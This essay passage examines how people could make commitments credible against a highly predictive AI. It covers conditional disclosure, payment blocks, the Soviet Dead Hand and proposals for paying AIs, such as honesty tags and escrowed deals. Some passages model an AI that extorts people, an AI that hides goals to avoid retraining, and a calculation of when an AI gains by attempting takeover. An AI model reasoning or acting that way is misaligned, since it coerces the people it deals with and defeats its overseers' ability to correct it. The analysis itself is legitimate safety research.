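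In Glass's game, the language model carries out whatever the document prescribes, so a player who planned to cheat would have to write a different document. A person, however, can write "I will share if you would" and then not share. The AI will treat her document as only one more piece of evidence about her and compare it with her record. She can improve that record by making small promises and keeping them where the AI can see. She can also admit to exceptions. If she accurately says that she would break her promise in one case in ten, an AI that moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma still has an expected payoff of 1.7 from cooperating.

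Critch and colleagues imagine two human organisations that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and confirm that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. The organisations then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction is self-fulfilling. It is still a conjecture that the logic can be made this simple. If one party were an AI, the human organisation could open its files to the AI, but it couldn't inspect the AI in return, as it would need to do before cooperating.

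### What openness costs

When interests conflict, letting the other side see one's resolve may also let it see one's weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more from an attack on the other place, so it won't attack if it has to guess. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it makes a low offer and they go to war.

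A resolute person faces the same choice in the demand game. Suppose she would refuse any open threat but pay 4 if the AI called the payment a fee, like the company director who would pay a "consultancy fee" but not a ransom. If only 10 per cent of people are resolute and the AI can't tell who they are, it presses everyone and she loses 16. Showing it her messages would reduce her loss to 4. But if 30 per cent are resolute, the AI leaves everyone alone, and she loses nothing unless she shows it her messages, in which case she loses 4.

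She may not be able to keep her messages private for long. Suppose 30 of 100 people are resolute, and 13 of them prove it by opening their messages. That leaves 17 resolute people among the other 87, just under 20 per cent. The AI then starts pressing everyone who hasn't opened their messages, including those 17. This gives the 17 a strong reason to open theirs too, and the bluffers can no longer hide among them. Economists call this process unravelling.

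DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player uses a device that reveals private information only to players whose own devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed deal. Anyone else learns nothing and faces punishment. The second country could then prove its strength to an opponent that had bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that players with these devices can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as the punishment would.

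Conditional commitments require each side to read the other's. A human who says "I will show you my messages if you won't use them against me" has to know whether the AI will keep its side, which brings back the problem that disclosure was meant to solve. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that a program's code may reveal its private information as soon as anyone reads it. They suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

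A person could try something similar by letting a separate, limited system read her messages, report to the AI only whether she is likely to keep a particular promise, and then delete its copy. She would have to trust that system without being able to read it, but it could be much simpler than the AI she is bargaining with and have no stake in the result. This only works if the AI hasn't already seen the messages. If it has handled her correspondence for years, it can already predict what she would pay if it called its demand a fee, and she can no longer make that disclosure conditional.

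## Can machines, contracts and institutions hold the commitment instead?

Someone who expects to give in to a threat can arrange for a machine, contract or institution to stop her. She might tell her bank to block all large payments for a month as soon as anyone threatens her. The AI then has to predict whether the block will hold, and her own courage matters only if she can lift it.

In the demand game, the AI presses only if the chance of a refusal is below 20 per cent. A block that works 95 per cent of the time easily deters the AI if nobody can lift it. If she can lift it with a phone call, and would do so nine times in ten, it holds only 9.5 per cent of the time and the AI presses her. If the bank also requires her sister's consent, the block holds 52 per cent of the time and the AI leaves her alone, even if the sister would agree half the time.

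A device can also go off by mistake. Suppose each side loses 16 in a false alarm, as it does in a refusal. A device that never fails to refuse protects her from demands, but she still loses 16 in a false alarm. Without the device, she would lose 4 by yielding to the AI's demand, so she is better off with it only if the chance of a false alarm is below 25 per cent. A block on a bank account should meet that standard easily. For a machine that launches nuclear missiles, the choice may be between giving up some territory and destroying the country, so even a tiny error rate could be too high.

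### The Soviet Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the Soviet military feared that an American first strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. It developed Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

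*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) dates the introduction of the Perimeter system to 1986. According to unconfirmed reports, the system would first launch special command missiles, which would radio launch orders to all surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty, but almost nothing else about it is official.

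Two people in a position to know disagreed about whether the system needed the official in the bunker. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in a 1992 interview reported in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets, so nobody had to push a button, although the system was switched on only in a crisis. The missile engineer Viktor Surikov told the interviewers the following year that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, but that the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it was never built.

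Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, agrees with Surikov on the main point and concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has ever let a computer start a war by itself.

The disagreement affects what an AI would have to predict. In both versions, it would have to predict whether the leaders would switch the system on. After that, only the sensors and rockets had to work in Korobushin's version, while in Surikov's an official in a bunker still had to decide whether to retaliate for a country that might no longer exist. An AI that could read the leaders' correspondence might predict their decision better than the official's, because it might know very little about the official. Officers sometimes depart from what their superiors expect. In 1983, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, the Soviet colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning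 of an American attack was an error and didn't report it.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a character makes this complaint about a fictional Soviet device. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson's explanation that the Soviets were secretive by habit and worried that the Americans would disable the system, but had also built it "to deter themselves". Presumably leaders who were sure of retaliating later had less reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

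Secrecy matters less if the other side is an AI that can find out about the device anyway. The device could then deter the AI without any announcement, unless the AI also learned how to disable it.

### Do people believe automated threats?

No government has openly used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such a threat in survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would launch the weapon automatically.

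In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did, and about 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 per cent. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that the computer would have the final say, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a clear effect on people's willingness to back down.

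The third experiment produced nearly the opposite pattern. Each of 117 Members of Parliament judged both versions of the threat. They were about nine points less likely to support defying Putin when the threat was automated, although they found both threats equally believable and put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine and wanted to avoid the worst case, or that they may have thought a computer would give them a better excuse for backing down.

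Neither reason would apply to the AI in the demand game. It has no voters, and its expected gain from pressing, 4 − 20q, depends only on its best estimate of q, not on how certain it is of that estimate. An AI that was especially averse to disasters might behave more like the MPs.

People in the first experiment also thought an automated system was over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake, even if NATO held back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could encourage the target to back down, but the fear only helps if backing down reduces the danger. In the version of the demand game where the human sometimes lashes out unprovoked, she needs a chance of refusal 0.8 points higher for each extra point of unprovoked risk. An extra 13 points of risk would therefore require about 10 more points, offsetting most of the 12 that automation added to the threat's credibility.

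All the participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, so the surveys skipped the hardest part of the problem, which is proving that the machine is real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a government is unlikely to share the system's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if a real doomsday machine is useful, governments have a reason to pretend to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest". An AI that could read the engineers' emails would be much harder to fool than an MP, so a real machine might influence it more than these surveys suggest, and a fake one wouldn't influence it at all.

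### Sending an agent

People can also bind themselves by sending someone else to bargain. Schelling's house buyer, for example, could send an agent with written authority to pay no more than $16,000. Once the seller has read the authorization, she can see that asking the agent for a higher price is pointless.

This fails if the buyer can secretly change the instructions. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so he would rather have the agent pay $18,000 than come back without it. A seller who realises this will ask for $18,000 and wait for the agent to phone the buyer for new instructions. A less suspicious seller might believe the letter, but an AI that predicts the phone call will ignore the letter from the start.

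Suppose a woman facing the AI in the demand game hands the decision to a lawyer, with instructions never to pay. Once the AI has pressed, she would save 12 by paying, so she would give the lawyer up to 12 to disregard his instructions. The AI could bribe him too, but it gains only 4 from pressing her, so it wouldn't press if it expected to spend more than that on a bribe. To make the lawyer refuse her bribe, giving in must cost him more than 12, or more than 16 if she and the AI pool their money. A penalty clause in his contract doesn't help if she can waive it. The penalty would have to go to someone who wouldn't let him off, such as a rival firm.

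Using an agent may help because the AI has less information about him than about the person he represents. If it has handled her correspondence for years but has never seen her lawyer's, it has to predict his behavior from how lawyers in general behave. But she may not know much about how he would behave either.

A human agent can also recognise a disguised demand. If the AI asks for a "consultancy fee" instead of a ransom, a lawyer will probably recognise it as a ransom, while a payment filter might let it through. But a lawyer who can use his judgement may also decide that it would be better to make an exception and pay.

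Blair (2014) describes declassified documents in which successive American presidents authorized generals and admirals to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. If any one of several officers can retaliate, retaliation is more likely than if it depended on one officer alone, but so is a launch nobody wanted. Soviet leaders rejected this kind of delegation because it went against their tradition of central control.

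### Why governments keep their hands free

Schelling and others thought states bound themselves by signing alliance treaties, creating a risk of accidental war, stationing small "tripwire" forces abroad, using mad or apparently mad leaders, and automating their decisions. Reiter finds that alliance treaties are loosely worded, and that since 1945 states have either avoided these devices or kept a way to back out when using them.

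A tripwire force is a good example. A few thousand soldiers can't stop an invasion, but their deaths might force their government to fight. Schelling saw the American garrison in West Berlin this way. Reiter concludes that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe as tripwires, and he doubts other countries would believe that such deaths would lead to war. He finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, which the treaties' loose wording helps explain.

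Reiter thinks states avoid some of these binding devices because they would work. He allows for exceptions, such as Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. His evidence relies heavily on Cold War crises, and he limits the argument to commitments to go to war. A woman who blocks her bank account for a month risks much less, so she has less reason to insist on a way out.

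According to Reiter, governments that want to look resolved prefer to "sink costs", which means paying for something before anyone challenges them. This shows that they care about the issue but leaves them free to back down later. Such spending can be good evidence between people who have to guess at each other's resolve. An AI that predicts well would already have a better estimate, so it would learn little from the spending unless the spending changed what the government would later do. A new base near the border might make a country more willing to fight by making fighting easier, but an expensive parade would not. If Reiter is right, the method governments prefer would lose most of its value against such an AI.

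The table lists who could undo each arrangement and what the AI would have to predict.

| Arrangement | Who can undo it? | What does the AI have to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal vow | The person who made it | Whether she will give in |
| Payment block with two signatures | She and her sister together | Whether both will agree to lift it |
| Agent with written instructions | The client, if she can change them, or the agent | Whether she will call, and whether he will listen |
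| Perimeter in Surikov's version | The leaders beforehand, the official in the bunker afterwards | Whether the leaders will turn it on and the official will launch |
| Loosely worded alliance | Whoever is in government at the time | Whether they will use the loophole |
| Bet with a third party | The third party | Whether it would cancel the bet, and for how much |

### Paying an AI later

An outside mechanism that enforces a promise could also help someone who wants an AI to rely on that promise. This matters to researchers who worry that an AI may end up with goals its developers never intended. *Being honest with AIs*, a post by Lukas Finnveden for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes offering such an AI a deal. The developer might pay it to reveal how its goals differ from the developer's, to do its best on tests of its abilities, or to monitor other AIs. The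 payment could be computing time or money for causes the AI cares about.

An AI can't enforce an ordinary contract, because it isn't a legal person and can't sue. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests using people as intermediaries. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. The AI company signs contracts with people the AI has reason to trust, agreeing to pay them if the AI keeps its promise. They promise to use the money for the AI's benefit. A court can enforce the company's contracts with them, but their promise to the AI depends on their honour.

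Redwood Research had earlier suggested a foundation with trustees who would represent the AIs' interests without doing anything illegal or dangerous to humanity. The AIs would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company. Redwood expected that the trustees would be hard to bind legally, so it wanted to choose people who believed in the mission. If the foundation existed early enough, AIs could also learn about it from their training data.

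Nardo places these on a scale by how much they rely on the courts, with a direct contract with the AI relying on them most, a foundation less, and named individuals least. Nardo later came to believe that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises. The commitment then depends on character again, though not necessarily that of whoever runs the company. Nardo suggests using whichever arrangement the AIs say they find most convincing. An AI that predicts people well should be good at picking trustees.

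One reader of the proposal suggested that the company deposit the payment with an escrow agent. The trusted people would only decide whether the AI had kept its side, so they would have no opportunity to keep the money for themselves. The company would have to pay at the start, which might discourage it from making the offer, but it would also have less to gain by going back on the deal later.

The date of payment is also a problem. Another reader, Raemon, argued that nobody should pay until civilisation can reliably detect and stop dangerous AIs, because an untrustworthy AI might use the money to cause harm. Nardo agrees for large sums but would make small payments sooner, such as a $100 donation to a malaria charity at the request of Anthropic's model Claude. Small payments give later AIs a record to examine, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone would pay a very large sum.

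In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said that it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. Storing the weights is cheap, so an AI might reasonably expect Anthropic to do it. But Anthropic did not promise to run the models again, and the commitment has not ended, so nobody can yet say that the company has kept it.

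### What can the AI believe?

An AI may predict people very well and still be unable to tell whether an offer is real. Its developers choose its training data and control what it sees. They often test it with invented situations, for example to find out whether it would seize power given the chance. Users can also pretend to work for the company. Even if the AI knows that an executive has never broken a promise, it may not know whether the executive actually made this one. A reader of Nardo's proposal objected that a company could fake the contract.

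Suppose an AI is deciding whether to confess to a hidden goal in return for payment. If it confesses, it loses 10 whether or not the offer is genuine, because the developers will retrain it. If the offer is genuine and the company pays, the AI receives 30. It should therefore confess only if the chance of being paid is above one third. It predicts that the company would honour a genuine offer 90 per cent of the time. But if only one in a hundred such offers is genuine and the rest are tests, its chance of being paid is 0.9 per cent, so it stays silent. Even if the company were certain to honour genuine offers, that chance would rise only to 1 per cent.

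The Redwood Research post suggests a signal to distinguish real offers from tests. A company would choose a string of text and promise never to lie to an AI when that string was present. It would announce the policy so that AIs could learn about it in training, and remove the string from users' input. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into rules for an imaginary company, MAGMA. Only designated administrators could use its pair of "honesty tags". They would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. MAGMA would train its models to distinguish the real tags from near copies.

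The table shows why these precautions matter. It assumes that every genuine offer carries the tags, and that one offer in a hundred is genuine.

| Share of false offers that carry the tags | Chance that a tagged offer is genuine | Chance that it is genuine and the company pays | Does the AI confess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 82% | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | 45% | Yes |
| 5% | 17% | 15% | No |
| 100% | 1% | 0.9% | No |

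The tags fail if more than about 1.7 per cent of false offers carry them. Forethought allows two exceptions to its ban on lying between the tags. First, text collected for early training may contain the tags next to false statements, since people will discuss them online. Second, MAGMA may test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand any possible input and the company can't filter the tags out, but it would first have to train that model not to trust them.

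Redwood Research knows of no method that would let a language model check a secret cryptographic key by itself. The model would need an outside tool, and the company could tamper with that tool, so a key may be no safer than a string of text.

The AI also has to believe the policy is real, and the company could have invented that too. Forethought hopes advanced models will be able to tell genuine online discussions from artificial ones, or will think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake them. Its draft would have MAGMA include internal messages about the policy in the training data, without removing evidence of violations. An AI that is good at predicting people might be able to judge from thousands of ordinary messages between employees how seriously they take the policy.

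Nardo expects an AI to find deals more believable when it has plenty of contact with the outside world. A company could easily fake an email from a well-known researcher, but a video call is harder to fake, and a complete working internet is harder still. Another researcher, David Manheim, pointed out that this contact also makes an AI harder to monitor. Nardo accepts this and wouldn't loosen a company's controls just to make its promises more convincing.

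Being honest with AIs also limits research. Developers learn a lot by putting models in strange situations, such as making one believe it works for a different company. If they tested fake deals this way, later models would have reason to doubt real ones. Redwood Research would therefore ban deception only in situations that resemble real negotiations. For other safety tests, a company could tell its AIs that some of what they have read is false, without saying which parts.

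Redwood Research's last proposal would give an AI a reason to help even if it can't tell whether an offer is real. The company would promise to compensate the AI for any harm it suffered by helping, especially if someone had deceived it. Finnveden expects future investigators, with the help of much more capable AIs, to be able to work out what happened and what would be fair. The company would have to keep the weights and the records of the conversation. In the example above, a promise to make up the 10 the AI loses by confessing would remove its risk, but only if it believed the promise. Forethought's draft is more cautious, stating only an intention to compensate AIs if MAGMA can do so without significantly harming its other interests.

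### Should anyone make these promises?

Some critics think that credible deals would make AIs more dangerous. Stephen Fowler, responding to Nardo, argued that they would give an AI new ways to manipulate society and make blackmail more credible. He didn't want prominent researchers to feel obliged to a machine, and expected the AIs that were best at manipulation to get the best terms. He also worried that individual researchers would make their own deals.

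A defender replied that if such deals are necessary, things have already gone wrong, and the deals could still limit the damage. The promises would have to affect only what people do in the distant future, once they are safe, and not what they decide during the dangerous period. The defender conceded that Fowler's point about individual deals made it more plausible that the whole idea would be harmful. A company could reduce that danger by letting only a few people make offers, as Forethought's draft does with its tags.

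Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Suppose the AI expects 30 from keeping the deal, 100 from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It should keep the deal if a takeover attempt has less than a 30 per cent chance of success. Above that, it should attempt the takeover even if it fully believes the promise. Nardo replied that the proposal is for AIs that couldn't easily take over ("Think Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000"), which makes such deals a temporary measure.

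It is also unclear who would receive the promise. Mitchell Porter pointed out that a deal lasting several years seems to need an agent with the same identity and intentions throughout, and Nardo agreed that no such agent existed in 2025. Forethought lists several things that could count as the individual, including a set of weights, a single conversation and a larger system made of many copies. Redwood Research imagines telling one copy that another has accepted a deal on its behalf. The copy being told would have to believe this and care about what the other had agreed to.

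Some readers doubted that courts would protect an AI. Raphael Roche argued that an AI would have good reason to distrust human judges applying human laws. He added that companies often do as little as they can to fulfil their contracts, and that an AI would know this. Nardo's named individuals avoid some of this difficulty, since a court would be enforcing a contract between humans. But a judge might still rule that a contract for the benefit of an AI was invalid.

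Future people may also decide not to keep the promise. The AI will already have helped, so they will be in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, and they may not be the people who made the promise. They might even have good reasons to refuse, for example if the AI turned out to want something cruel. Redwood Research replies that people who believe AIs can be wronged will have a moral reason to keep such promises, and that this belief may become more common. A company that still needed help from newer AIs would also have a practical reason.

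An AI's skill at predicting individuals is of limited use when an institution makes the commitment. The AI may have read every message a company's current executives have written, but it has no such record for executives the company hasn't hired yet. For a payment due in twenty years, it would have to judge the institution itself, or ask for the money to be put in escrow while the people it can predict are still in charge.
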